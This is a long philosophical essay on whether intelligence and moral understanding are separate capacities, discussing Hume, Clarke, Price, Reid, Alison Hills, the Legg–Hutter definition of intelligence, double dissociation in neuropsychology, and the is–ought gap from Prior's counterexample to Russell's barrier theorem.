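# Are Intelligence and Moral Understanding Separate Capacities?

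## What is meant by intelligence, moral understanding and separability

Intelligence is, roughly, skill in reasoning, learning and solving problems. Moral understanding is a grasp of what is right or wrong and why. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether these are two capacities or one, and so about whether a mind could be highly intelligent yet have no moral understanding. David Hume held in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that we discover facts by reason but tell right from wrong by feeling. On his view, someone who lacked the feeling could know every fact about an action and still find nothing wrong with it. Socrates, by contrast, argues in several of Plato's dialogues that virtue is a kind of knowledge, so that anyone who fully knows what is good will do it, and people who do wrong do it out of ignorance.

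Both summaries need qualification. Philosophers often describe Hume's position as the "fact–value distinction", the claim that statements about what is the case differ in kind from statements about what is good or ought to be done. The term came after Hume, who wrote of reason and sentiment, and of "is" and "ought". Plato never speaks in his own person in the dialogues, and the dialogues do not agree with one another. In the *Meno*, Socrates argues that virtue is knowledge but later allows that true belief can guide action just as well.

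### What a brilliant wrongdoer lacks

Francis Bacon was a leading philosopher of scientific method. As Lord Chancellor, he also headed a high court. In 1621 Parliament tried him for corruption, chiefly for taking money from people with cases before him, and on 30 April he confessed to all 28 articles. Nobody supposes that Bacon lacked reasoning power, so what did he lack?

Bacon could have gone wrong at any of several points between the facts and the action. He may have described the bribe to himself as a customary gift. He may have understood the facts but failed to infer that a judge ought to refuse the money. He may have known that inference as textbook reasoning without sincerely judging that it was wrong to take this particular bribe. He may have judged it wrong but felt no motivation to refuse, or less than he felt to take the money. Or the fault may lie in his ultimate goals, if he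 put rank and comfort above justice among the things he wanted for their own sake.

Intelligence and goodness might separate at any of five steps: describing, inferring, judging, motivation and the choice of ultimate goals. A person can hold that they separate at one step but not at another. Bacon's confession shows that he could make the moral judgement in April 1621, but not whether he made it while he was taking the money.

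### Two meanings of intelligence

The best-known formal definition of intelligence comes from two computer scientists, Legg and Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they surveyed psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they then expressed as a formula.

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

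- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$. An agent here is any rule that takes the history so far and gives probabilities for the next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment. At each turn it sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
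- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits counts about a thousand times as much as one of 20.

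So an agent scores highly if it collects a lot of reward across many environments, with simple ones counting most. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so real tests can only approximate the formula.

The reward comes from the environment, along with the observations, and this matters for the dispute between Hume and Plato. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins after a right guess. A clever player will notice if the coins are biased and change the guess, but takes it as given that the coins are worth having. Suppose one environment rewards nursing the sick and another rewards poisoning them. If programs of equal length describe the two, they have equal weight in the sum, and an agent with a very high score will excel at both.

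Legg and Hutter's definition separates intelligence from good values by construction. Plato's Socrates could accept that a poisoner might score highly and reply that the formula leaves out the most important knowledge, which is knowledge of what is worth pursuing. The main technical objection to the formula does not affect this separation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, which Legg and Hutter use to justify how they weight those environments. Other weights would rank agents differently, but the rewards would still come from outside the agent.

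Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, call this kind of ability instrumental intelligence and contrast it with general intelligence, the broad capacity people mean when they call a human intelligent. An agent with general intelligence can reason about its own goals. They suggest that a person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, whereas the standard formal models keep the reward function fixed however capable the agent becomes. They draw the distinction while arguing about whether greater intelligence would correct an agent's ultimate goals.

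This broader definition is not neutral either. Anyone who includes the assessment of goals in the definition of "intelligence" has already conceded part of Plato's position, but only part. People do revise their goals after thinking about them, and Hume could accept this while insisting that some other desire caused each revision.

### Moral understanding

The philosopher Alison Hills has given the most detailed account of what it takes to understand a moral truth. In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (2015), Hills uses the example of a rise in sales tax that is unjust because it falls hardest on the poor. To understand why the rise is unjust, a person must judge that it is, and for that reason, and must be able, at least to some extent, to do six things:

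1. follow someone else's explanation of why the rise is unjust;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude that the rise is unjust on learning that it falls hardest on the poor;
4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, such as a flat fee on every household;
5. give the right reason on learning that the rise is unjust;
6. give the right reason in the similar case too.

These abilities come in degrees, and people can be wrong about whether they have them. They also require the moral claim to be true, so nobody can understand why the tax is unjust if it is fair.

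On Hills's account, a person can know what is right by trusting someone else, without understanding why it is right. Hills imagines a person whose gravely ill friend asks for help in dying. Unsure what to do, the person asks a parish priest, who says that helping is acceptable but gives no reasons. If the priest is right and reliable, the person now knows what is right and can act on it, but could not explain it or apply it to the next case. Hills also holds that a person can understand why something is wrong without knowing that it is. Someone who reads in a generally unreliable textbook that Pol Pot was responsible for millions of deaths may understand perfectly well why he was evil, but does not know that he was, because the book is such a poor basis for the belief.

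Motivation is also distinct from moral understanding. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), Hills retells the philosopher Karen Jones's case of Peter, who is sincerely committed to avoiding sexism and racism but recognises only blatant instances and cannot see how to extend the words to subtle new ones. He has the motivation but lacks much of the understanding. Conversely, a person may simply see that helping the needy is right but, in Hills's phrase, not "care all that much".

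Conduct is limited evidence of either intelligence or moral understanding. Kant described two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Hills adds a third, who does so only because somebody said it was right. An observer who saw only the transactions could not tell the three apart.

Some philosophers think Hills's list is incomplete. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) describes a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a vital medicine and raise the price. The manager can explain exactly why this would be wrong: nobody could justify it to the patients. But he asks why he should have to justify himself to anyone, concludes that he should maximise profit, and goes ahead. Dishaw compares him with a second manager who concludes that he should not do it but does it anyway because the money is too tempting. The second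 manager's only fault is in his motivation, whereas the first has also made a mistake in thought. Although he correctly explains why the act is wrong, he fails to see that its wrongness counts against doing it.

Dishaw's comparison gives two ways of imagining Bacon on the day he took the money, and it shows how much depends on the definition of understanding. None of Hills's six abilities involves caring about anything, so a clever but indifferent person might have them all. If understanding also includes seeing what wrongness implies for one's own choice, as Dishaw argues, fewer wrongdoers will count as having it, and Plato's position becomes more plausible. Dishaw also objects that a journalist who weighs the right considerations but narrowly reaches the wrong conclusion, and so lies to her family, surely understands something. On Hills's list, she does not understand why the right act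 is right, because she does not believe that it is.

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa treats moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong and finds Hills's list too narrow, in part because it leaves out what people learn from their own experience. Someone who has suffered a public humiliation may notice that a joke is cruel long before she can explain why. This seems a fair objection to treating moral understanding as only the ability to explain. Hills's list is still a useful baseline, because explanation and the judging of new cases are what researchers can most easily test.

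Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. Cognitivism is the view that moral judgements are beliefs, while non-cognitivists hold that they are something more like desires, emotions or commitments. A cognitivist need not be a realist. A simple subjectivist, for example, thinks that moral judgements are beliefs whose truth depends on the believer's own attitudes. If realism and cognitivism are both correct, moral truths are at least the sort of thing that an intelligent mind might discover, although that mind would not necessarily care about them. If non-cognitivism is correct, reasoning that produces only beliefs about the facts has not yet produced a moral judgement.

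### Four meanings of "separable"

The claim that intelligence and moral understanding are separable can mean that they are logically independent, so that nothing about one follows from the other. It can also mean that different mental processes produce them, that each can fail while the other survives, or that they are uncorrelated, so that knowing how much of one a person has doesn't help predict how much they have of the other. People easily confuse these claims, but any of them can be true when another is false.

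Two properties can be logically equivalent even though a person can measure one and fail to measure the other. A triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, yet a child may be able to measure the sides with a ruler and have no idea how to use a protractor. Conversely, a proof that no moral conclusion follows from facts alone would not settle whether the same intelligence handles both factual and moral questions.

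Two abilities can fail separately even if they depend on the same process. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, repeats an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice about two patients with blind patches in different parts of the visual field. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other has the reverse problem. It would be odd to conclude that people have one visual system for 9 degrees and another for 15. Conversely, two distinct systems may fail together because they lie so close in the brain that almost any injury to one damages the other.

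Correlation is an equally poor guide to whether two capacities are separate. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Legg and Hutter point out that *g* is a statistical correlation and is compatible with several distinct abilities, such as an unusually developed musical sense on top of a high general level. The absence of a correlation can also mislead. Among practising surgeons, eyesight may not correlate with skill because all of them see well enough to operate, but a blind surgeon would still have difficulty operating.

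Neuropsychologists' standard method for testing whether two capacities can fail separately is to look for a double dissociation, in which one patient does normally on task A and badly on task B, while another does the reverse. Davies gives a classic case from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could not commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat six digits in order. His case fitted a model in which long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs, and something more. A later patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits after a head injury, yet learned new material normally. The model could not explain KF's case, and the balance of support shifted to one in which memories can reach long-term storage by a separate route.

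A single patient is weak evidence for separate systems because damage to one system may impair a hard task and spare an easy one. Someone who can still read common words but not rare ones has not lost a special faculty for rare words. Even a pair of patients can mislead if one is more badly injured and performance on the two tasks declines at different rates. Shallice therefore compares the patients with each other, requiring the first to do better than the second on task A and the second to do better than the first on task B. Davies argues that even this pattern does not prove that the systems are separate, although separate systems are the best explanation for it.

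Bacon is at most the HM half of such a pair. A brilliant man without moral understanding, if that is what he was, fits both the view that the two capacities are separate and the view that moral understanding needs everything intelligence needs and something more. Telling these views apart would require finding someone with sound moral understanding and markedly weak general reasoning. Hills's definition itself makes such a person hard to find, because it requires explanations and inferences, while Sliwa's leaves rather more room.

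## Hume: reason finds the facts, feeling makes the moral distinction

Hume directed his arguments about reason and morality against Samuel Clarke, an Anglican clergyman and philosopher who thought that people come to know right from wrong in much the way they come to know geometry. In *Proposition I* of a book of lectures from 1706, Clarke argued that the relations among things and people make some ways of behaving fit and others unfit. For instance, it is fitter to rescue an innocent man from danger than to let him die, even if nobody has promised to rescue him. Clarke thought that a person who denied this would be like someone who looks at the sun and denies that there is any light.

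Fairness is Clarke's clearest example. If a woman judges it unreasonable for her neighbour to cheat her, she thereby judges it unreasonable for her to cheat him in similar circumstances. Clarke wrote that denying this is like agreeing that two and three equal five but insisting that five does not equal two and three. He admitted that learned people disagree about hard cases, but argued that right and wrong still differ, just as red and blue are different colours even when one shades into the other so gradually that nobody can say where it ends.

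Duncan (2025), in *Morality and Relations before Hume*, finds three connected things in Clarke's account: a relation, the fitness of acting a certain way because of it, and a duty on rational beings to act that way. It is unclear how Clarke gets from the relation to the fitness. For example, the fact that God created human beings seems to make it fit for them to worship God only if creators deserve worship. Clarke usually writes as though people just see the fitness when they see the relation. Hume traced theories of this kind back to the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, but Duncan concludes that Hume's criticisms mostly fit Clarke.

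Clarke thought that people can see what is right and still not do it. An uncorrupted will follows reason, as God's always does, but human beings are free to refuse. He thought that people cannot help assenting to plain duties, just as they cannot help assenting to a proof they understand, even while passion or self-interest leads them to do the opposite. As evidence, he pointed out that a robber would rather get the same money without murder, even if he were sure of escaping punishment, and that people who cheat others complain of injustice when they are cheated. On this view, Bacon could have seen that the bribe was wrong as clearly as he saw that two and two make four, and still have taken it.

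### The argument from motivation

Hume prepared his reply in Book 2 of the *Treatise*, where *Of the influencing motives of the will* divides reasoning into two kinds. One compares ideas, as arithmetic does, and the other works out causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. If he wanted nothing, the sum would not move him to do anything. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another makes no difference to a person who cares about neither. In both cases reason directs an impulse but does not produce it.

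Hume inferred that reason cannot resist a passion either, because only a contrary impulse can stop an impulse, and reason cannot produce one. He therefore wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

People do seem to find their reason holding them back, though. Hume attributed this to what he called calm passions, such as kindness to children and the love of life, which disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason. In his view, strength of mind is the victory of calm passions over violent ones. This answer is ingenious, but if a calm passion feels just like reason, nobody can tell by introspection which of them restrained him, so introspection no longer supports Hume over Clarke.

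In Book 3, Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, puts the result to work:

1. Morals influence people's passions and actions.
2. Reason alone never does.
3. So the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason.

Hume appealed to common experience to support the first premise. People often avoid an action because they think it is unjust, and teaching morality would be pointless if such thoughts never deterred anyone.

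Both premises are open to doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the first has to mean that moral judgements move people by themselves, without any further passion, and Hume offers no support for this. A rationalist could say that a judge who refuses a bribe does so because she thinks it wrong and also wants to do what is right. As for the second premise, Hume himself held that a belief about a coming pleasure or pain can produce a desire. He also held that only experience can teach us what causes what, so he could not rule out in advance that some other belief might produce a desire too.

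The inference also has a gap. Bread can nourish people and a baker cannot, but it does not follow that a baker cannot make bread. If we say that the baker does nourish people, by way of the bread, then reason too might move people by way of the moral judgements it produces, and Clarke would deny the second premise. So the argument is either invalid or relies on a premise that Clarke disputes. Hume's survey of reasoning in Book 2 does not close the gap, because it covers only arithmetic and causes, and Clarke also believed in moral reasoning.

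Some commentators read the argument more modestly, as a claim about two activities. Telling right from wrong moves people and comparing ideas does not, so the two must be different. This version avoids the problem with the baker, but it still needs the premise that moral judgement moves people by itself. Modern philosophers who restate the argument in terms of belief and desire must defend the same premise.

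### Passions are neither true nor false

Hume had another argument for separating reason from passion, which doesn't depend on causation. He thought an idea is true when it matches what it represents, but a passion represents nothing. Hume wrote that a man's anger no more refers to anything else than his being thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall does. So a passion can never contradict the truth, and we can never use reason to condemn one.

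Hume allowed that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, such as fear of a danger that does not exist, or when someone acting on it chooses means that will not achieve the end. In both cases the mistake is in the belief. Someone who makes neither mistake may, in Hume's view, prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason. He may even prefer what he admits is the lesser good for himself.

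Hume then extended the point to actions, which can deserve praise or blame but cannot be true or false. Deserving praise therefore cannot be the same as being reasonable. This counts directly against Clarke's claim that injustice in action is the same thing as contradiction in theory. If error were the essence of vice, Hume argued, a mistake about an apple would be as wicked as a mistake about a kingdom, and all vices would be equally bad, because truth does not come in degrees. He was harsher on William Wollaston's theory that immoral acts are wrong because they convey falsehoods. Hume objected that, on this theory, a man who sleeps with his neighbour's wife does wrong only if someone might see them through the window and take her for his own wife, so he could make himself innocent by closing the shutters.

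The comparison of anger with thirst is not convincing. A woman who is angry with her brother for lying about their father's will is angry *at him* and *about the lie*, and thirst has nothing like this structure. Hume could say that her belief about the lie merely accompanies her anger, but if the two were separate, it is hard to see what would make the anger about the lie.

Even if the comparison held, it would not settle the main dispute. Murders and earthquakes are neither true nor false, but it may still be true that an earthquake was strong or that a murder was wrong. Clarke would have to stop saying that injustice is a kind of contradiction, but he could still say that reason discovers which acts are unjust.

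### The oak and the murder

So Hume also had to show that reason has nothing of this sort to discover. He argued that if reason discovers vice, vice must be either a relation or a matter of fact. He counted only four relations that allow demonstrative proof: resemblance, contrariety, degrees in a quality, and proportions in quantity or number. All four also hold between lifeless objects, which nobody praises or blames. Hume thought that if Clarke had some other relation in mind, he should say which.

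Hume gives the example of an oak that drops an acorn, which grows into a sapling that eventually grows taller than its parent and kills it. The parent caused the sapling's existence and the sapling caused the parent's destruction, which are the same relations as when a child murders a parent. Yet nobody thinks the sapling is wicked, so the wickedness of parricide cannot consist in those relations.

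One could object that a sapling, unlike a murderer, does not intend anything. Hume anticipated this objection and answered that the murderer's will is only the cause of the deed, just as the laws of matter cause the sapling to destroy its parent tree. He held that the relations between parent and offspring are the same in both cases. In *Moral Reason versus Moral Feeling*, Fieser (2001) sides with Clarke on this point. Fieser thinks Clarke can answer Hume by naming a narrower relation, the intentional killing of an innocent person, which excludes both trees and people who have murderous thoughts but do not act on them.

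That seems right. Intending someone's death is a way of being related to that person, and Hume gives no good reason to count that intention as a cause but leave it out of the description. Decades earlier, Clarke had drawn his own contrast between people and trees, in which the agent's knowledge was part of the relation. He wrote that a tree that bears no fruit in good soil is far less irregular than a rational being who knows what God has done for him and makes no return.

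A second example is harder for Clarke. Animals have will and appetite, yet nobody calls it a crime when they mate with close relatives. A rationalist might say that animals lack the reason to see that incest is wrong. Hume replies that the wrongness must exist before anyone can see it, so incest among animals would be wrong whether or not they noticed. But the rationalist can answer that the animals don't know they are related. This explanation is not circular, because it appeals to ignorance of a fact rather than ignorance of a wrong. Hume himself excuses Oedipus on the same ground, because Oedipus did not know that the man he killed was his father.

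The narrower relation still leaves open what makes the intentional killing of an innocent person wrong. Hume turns from relations to matters of fact and asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. The reader will find motives, passions, thoughts and a decision, but "the vice entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object." Hume says you find it only when you look inward and notice a feeling of disapproval. He compares vice to colour and heat, which the science of his day took to be perceptions in the mind and not qualities of objects.

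Years later, Hume restated the case in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry*, using the example of ingratitude. An ungrateful person repays kindness with ill will, which is its contrary. Someone who repays ill will with kindness produces the same contrariety, but people admire him for it. Hume adds that Euclid explained every property of the circle but never mentioned its beauty, because its beauty is an effect on the people who look at it.

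One might object that Hume's search for wrongness among the facts of a murder is set up to fail. A full list of the pieces on a chessboard and their squares does not include checkmate, yet a player who knows the rules can find the checkmate by understanding, not feeling. When rationalists likewise say that a murder is wrong because it breaks the rule of right, Hume asks how they know the rule. If they answer that reason works it out from the moral relations between actions, their reasoning is circular, because they also use the rule to explain those relations. The murder argument is best taken as a challenge to rationalists to show how reason finds the rule, not as proof that it cannot. Clarke's answer that the rule is self-evident does not show how.

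Hume closes the discussion by complaining that moralists slip from "is" to "ought" without explaining how the new relation can be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it".

### From the facts to the feeling

Hume argues that people distinguish virtue from vice by feeling rather than reason. Contemplating a good character gives them a particular kind of pleasure, and contemplating a bad one gives them a particular kind of uneasiness. Good wine and good music also both give pleasure, but the pleasures differ in kind, so nobody calls the wine harmonious. Similarly, satisfaction at a rival's failure is not moral disapproval of the rival. A feeling counts as moral only when it comes from considering someone's character in general, without regard to one's own interest.

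Hume's example of a wicked man is the Roman emperor Nero, who had his mother Agrippina killed. According to the historian Tacitus, Nero first sent her to sea in a boat built to collapse. She swam ashore, so he sent men to kill her and claimed that she had tried to have him assassinated.

A Roman who heard the news would first have to find out whether Agrippina had really sent an assassin and whether Nero had given the order. Hume insists that people must suspend judgement until they have settled such questions, because nobody can say whether a killer is a criminal without knowing who attacked whom. In geometry people reason from known relations to unknown ones, but in morals they need every relevant fact before they reach a verdict, and the verdict adds no new fact.

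The next step is sympathy, by which Hume meant a mechanism that lets us share other people's emotions, not a feeling of pity. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a person first sees the signs of someone's emotion, or its usual causes, and forms an idea of that emotion. For example, seeing instruments laid out for another patient's surgery brings to mind fear and pain. Each of us also has a constant and very vivid impression of himself, and some of this vividness passes to the idea, more of it if the other person is similar to us or close by. When the idea becomes vivid enough, it turns into the emotion itself. Our Roman thinks of Agrippina as the armed men come in, and begins to feel some of her fear.

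Sympathy alone would be a poor basis for moral judgment. One of Agrippina's friends would feel a great deal, a courtier whom Nero had just promoted would feel less, and a reader two thousand years later would feel less still. Yet they would all call the murder wicked. Hume explains this agreement by saying that people learn to correct for their own position by taking up a common point of view, that of the people who deal directly with the person being judged. They also correct for luck, which is why we can admire a man's generosity even when prison prevents him from helping anyone.

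The result is blame for the character that the deed reveals. In Hume's view, to feel this kind of uneasiness when considering Nero's character is to feel that he was vicious, so we don't infer his vice from the uneasiness.

Judging the murder of a mother takes little reasoning once the facts are known, but other cases take a great deal. In *Of the General Principles of Morals*, the opening section of the same *Enquiry*, Hume says that people often have to draw fine distinctions, make distant comparisons and examine complicated relations before the right feeling can arise. He likens this to the fine arts, where argument can correct bad taste. Justice requires the most reasoning, because a single just act may do more harm than good and the benefit comes from everyone following the general rule.

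Bacon, for example, sometimes ruled against people who had bribed him, and someone who looked only at those cases might wonder what harm the bribes had done. To see the harm, one has to consider what happens to courts when judges take presents from litigants, and only after seeing it can one feel sympathy for the people harmed.

For Hume, then, feeling makes the final moral judgement, but in complicated cases a lot of reasoning has to come first. He therefore gives us no reason to expect sound judgement about such cases from a weak reasoner. On his account, a person who reasoned badly might condemn Nero but see nothing wrong in Bacon's conduct, while a brilliant person with no moral feelings would condemn neither of them.

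### Knowing virtue and conforming the will to it

Of the five steps between the facts and the action, Hume separates inferring from judging, but not judging from motivation. The feeling that constitutes the judgement is a pleasure or an uneasiness, and these move people to act. Reason, he writes, is "cool and disengaged", while taste "becomes a motive to action". Clarke instead joins moral judgement to reason and allows that the will may not follow it. If Bacon sincerely judged that he ought to refuse the money, Hume has to say that Bacon felt at least some reluctance to take it, and that a stronger passion overcame that reluctance.

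Hume appears to contradict this in one sentence of the *Treatise*: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." If a person could know virtue without being moved by it at all, morals would no more move people to act than arithmetic does, and the first premise of the motivation argument would be false.

The context removes some of the difficulty, because Hume is attacking the claim that moral relations bind every rational mind, including God's. To prove this claim, someone must show that the relations exist and also that perceiving them necessarily moves any well-disposed mind, however different from ours. But we can learn what moves a mind only from experience, and nobody has experience of all possible minds. Hume also uses "knowing virtue" in the sense Clarke's followers gave it, which is perceiving a relation, and he never thought that perceiving a relation moved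 anyone.

A person can also feel some pull towards virtue without conforming their will to it. Hume says that in Nero's heart revenge, fear or interest "prevailed" over the sentiments of duty and humanity, which implies that Nero had those sentiments. He felt at that moment that he was doing wrong and did it anyway, which is consistent with a theory on which moral feelings compete with other passions and often lose.

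The common point of view raises a deeper problem. Hume concedes that people sometimes cannot correct their feelings and correct only what they say. Nero's courtier may call the murder wicked, and mean it, while feeling almost nothing. Either he has made a moral judgement, in which case moral judgements do not always move the people who make them, or he has not, in which case much of what passes for moral judgement is something else.

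Some interpreters think Hume distinguishes the moral feeling from a moral belief that copies it. This would explain the courtier, and also the later Nero, who according to Hume soon could no longer feel the horror that others felt at him. Nero might still have believed that it is wicked to kill one's mother, as a man who has lost his sight may still believe that blood is red. But the more Hume allows for such beliefs, the weaker his motivation argument becomes, because a belief of this sort might not motivate the person who holds it.

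### Price and Reid

Richard Price, a Welsh minister and philosopher, replied to the sentimentalists in *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758). Hume had assumed that every simple idea copies an earlier impression, so when he found no impression of vice in the murder, he looked for one in the spectator. Price rejected this assumption and argued that the understanding is itself a source of simple ideas, including cause, equality, right and wrong. On this view, the wrongness of a murder can't be identified with any of the other facts about it, because a simple idea can't be defined in other terms.

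Price also took the opposite view of motivation. He agreed that moral judgements move people, and thought it inconceivable that anyone could see that he ought to do something and not be moved at all. He concluded that reason can move us. This reverses Hume's motivation argument and shows how much that argument depends on its second premise, that reason alone cannot move us. Hume would ask how Price could know that every rational being is moved in this way, and Price could answer only that it seems obvious. A further difficulty, like the one about calm passions, is that people might be unable to tell by introspection whether they have an intuition that an act is wrong or a quiet feeling against it.

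The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid agreed with Hume that people often condemn an action without reasoning about it. In *The nature and obligatoriness of a contract*, Reid says that adults see the baseness of lying by an immediate perception rather than by a chain of reasoning. As evidence, he notes that even liars disapprove of lying in others, and that everyone resents being deceived. Hume could accept all of this and call the perception a feeling.

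Reid was less fair to Hume on the motive of duty. Hume held that an action is virtuous only if human nature contains some motive for it besides a sense of its virtue. Reid thought this absurd because it would mean that a judge who decides a case purely out of respect for justice does nothing virtuous. Hume's reason was that to approve of an act is to approve of the motive behind it, so the motive cannot originally be approval of the act. But he knew that honest people repay their debts out of regard for honesty. He took this as a sign that honesty depends on human conventions, but still considered it a virtue.

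Reid's main objection to Hume is about what people mean when they make moral remarks. Jaffro (2006) observes in *What is Wrong with Reid’s Criticism of Hume on Moral Approbation* that Reid and Hume share some premises about feelings but disagree about whether approval is a real judgement or merely a feeling. If a friend says that a man behaved well, you can disagree without insulting her. If she says instead that his behaviour gave her a pleasant feeling, contradicting her amounts to accusing her of lying or of not knowing her own mind. So the two remarks cannot mean the same thing, although Hume at one point says that calling an action vicious means "nothing, but that" one has a feeling of blame on contemplating it.

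The objection succeeds against that sentence but has less force against the theory as a whole, because Hume's common point of view gives two people something to disagree about. Your friend may have overlooked a fact or been swayed by her liking for the man, and you can tell her so without doubting that she felt what she says she did.

Reid also thought that if morality rested on feeling, a change in the human constitution could turn what is now vice into virtue, and he considered this reason enough to reject the theory. Hume cannot answer this objection by clarifying his theory, because he accepts that moral distinctions depend on our constitution. He wrote that the standard of reason is eternal and comes from the nature of things, while the standard of taste comes from "the internal frame and constitution of animals". Creatures with a different constitution could know everything we know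 about Agrippina's death and feel no blame, and on Hume's view they would not have missed any fact.

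## Whether an "ought" can be deduced from an "is"

Suppose some creatures knew every fact about Agrippina's death but felt no blame. Philosophers who think these creatures could not deduce that Nero ought not to have killed her usually cite Hume's law, the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion. Descriptive premises state only what is the case, while a normative conclusion states what someone ought to do or may do. Premises entail a conclusion when it is logically impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false.

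Hume himself claimed less than Hume's law does. He demanded an explanation for the slip from "is" to "ought", but he did not prove that none could be given. He also wanted to show that reason does not perceive the difference between virtue and vice, which is a claim about the mind, whereas Hume's law is only about which sentences follow from which. Price could have accepted the law without changing his view, because he thought that people see right and wrong directly rather than deducing them from other facts.

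Hume's law bears on inferring, one of the five steps between the facts and the action. "Bacon took money from people with cases before him" does not entail "Bacon ought to have refused it". The conclusion follows if we add that judges ought to refuse money from litigants, but that premise is itself normative. The law also assumes that we can sort sentences into descriptive and normative, which is hard when a word such as "cruel" seems to be both.

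### Tea-drinking and the New Zealanders

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior, himself a New Zealander, showed that the law as just stated is false. Pigden (2025), in a review of Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, sets out his best-known example as a pair of arguments. One of them adds an "or":

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

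This is valid, because "either A or B" is true whenever A is. The other argument takes the "or" away again:

- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- Either tea-drinking is common in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- Therefore, every New Zealander ought to be shot.

This is valid too, and Hume's law fails whether or not the "either–or" sentence is a moral one. If it is, adding the "or" took us from a fact about tea to a moral conclusion. If it isn't, removing the "or" took us from two non-moral premises to a moral conclusion.

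*A Farewell to Fragility* (Humberstone, 2024) objects to calling the sentence "mixed" and leaving it out of the law. Humberstone argues that the law was supposed to stop us drawing moral conclusions from anything outside morality, which includes mixed sentences that are not moral.

Still, nobody could learn from these arguments that anyone ought to be shot. If tea-drinking is common in England, the argument for shooting people has a false premise. If it is not common, the "either–or" sentence is true only if New Zealanders ought to be shot, so we would already need to know that they ought to be shot to know that the sentence is true. Prior refuted the law as stated, but there seems to be something right in it that a better formulation would capture.

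### Idle words

Pigden proposed such a formulation in 1989. If we replace "every New Zealander ought to be shot" with "every New Zealander is a hedgehog" in the argument that adds the "or", the argument is still valid, so its validity doesn't depend on the moral words in its conclusion. But if we make the same replacement in the premise of the argument that takes the "or" away, its moral conclusion no longer follows. That argument depends on the moral words in its premise, so it has a moral premise. On Pigden's revised law, if a moral term appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can always replace that term in this way without making the argument invalid.

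Pigden holds that we can't deduce an "ought" from an "is" for the same reason that we can't deduce a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention hedgehogs. In a valid argument, whether about morality or anything else, we get out only what we put in.

The repair does not apply to logical words such as "not" and "or", and many logicians treat "ought" and "permitted" as logical words too. They accept, for example, that whatever is necessarily the case is permitted. "Permitted" is not idle in this inference, because the inference fails if we replace it with "forbidden". Pigden therefore has to say that the inference is not a matter of logic. Russell (2022), in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, replies that people who argue about Hume's law do not have such a narrow idea of logic in mind.

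### Russell's barrier theorem

Russell, a philosopher of logic, sorts sentences by what it would take to make them false, and not by the words they contain. The proof uses models, which are simplified pictures of how things might be. Each has four parts:

- $W$ is a set of possible worlds, that is, of complete ways things could be.
- $@$ is the world in $W$ that counts as the actual one.
- $I$ records which basic sentences are true at each world.
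- $S$ is a selection of one or more worlds from $W$, the "superb" worlds, in which everything is as it ought to be.

"It ought to be that p" is true in a model if p is true at every superb world, and "it is permitted that p" is true if p is true at at least one superb world. A conclusion follows from a set of premises if it is true in every model where all the premises are true.

Only $S$ concerns values, so to change only the normative part of a model, we select different superb worlds and leave everything else alone. Russell calls this a shift. A sentence is normative if it is true in some model and a shift of that model makes it false. It is descriptive if no shift ever makes it false.

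Suppose, then, that we have descriptive premises and a normative conclusion. Take a model in which the premises are true, and suppose that some shift of it makes the conclusion false. The premises are still true after the shift, because they are descriptive. So we have a model with true premises and a false conclusion, and the conclusion does not follow. Writing $\Gamma$ for the premises and $\varphi$ for the conclusion, Russell has proved:

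$$\Gamma \not\models \varphi \quad \text{unless } \varphi \text{ is true in every shift of every model of } \Gamma$$

Here is a two-line example:

- Bacon took the money.
- Therefore, Bacon ought to have refused the money.

A model with two worlds is enough to test it. In the actual world Bacon takes the money, and in the other he refuses it.

| | Superb world | "Bacon took the money" | "Bacon ought to have refused" |
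|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | the one where he refuses | true | true |
| After the shift | the one where he takes it | true | false |

The shift leaves the factual premise true but makes the "ought" conclusion false, so the argument is invalid. Adding the premise "If Bacon took the money, he ought to have refused it" makes the argument valid, but the same shift makes the new premise false, so the new premise is normative.

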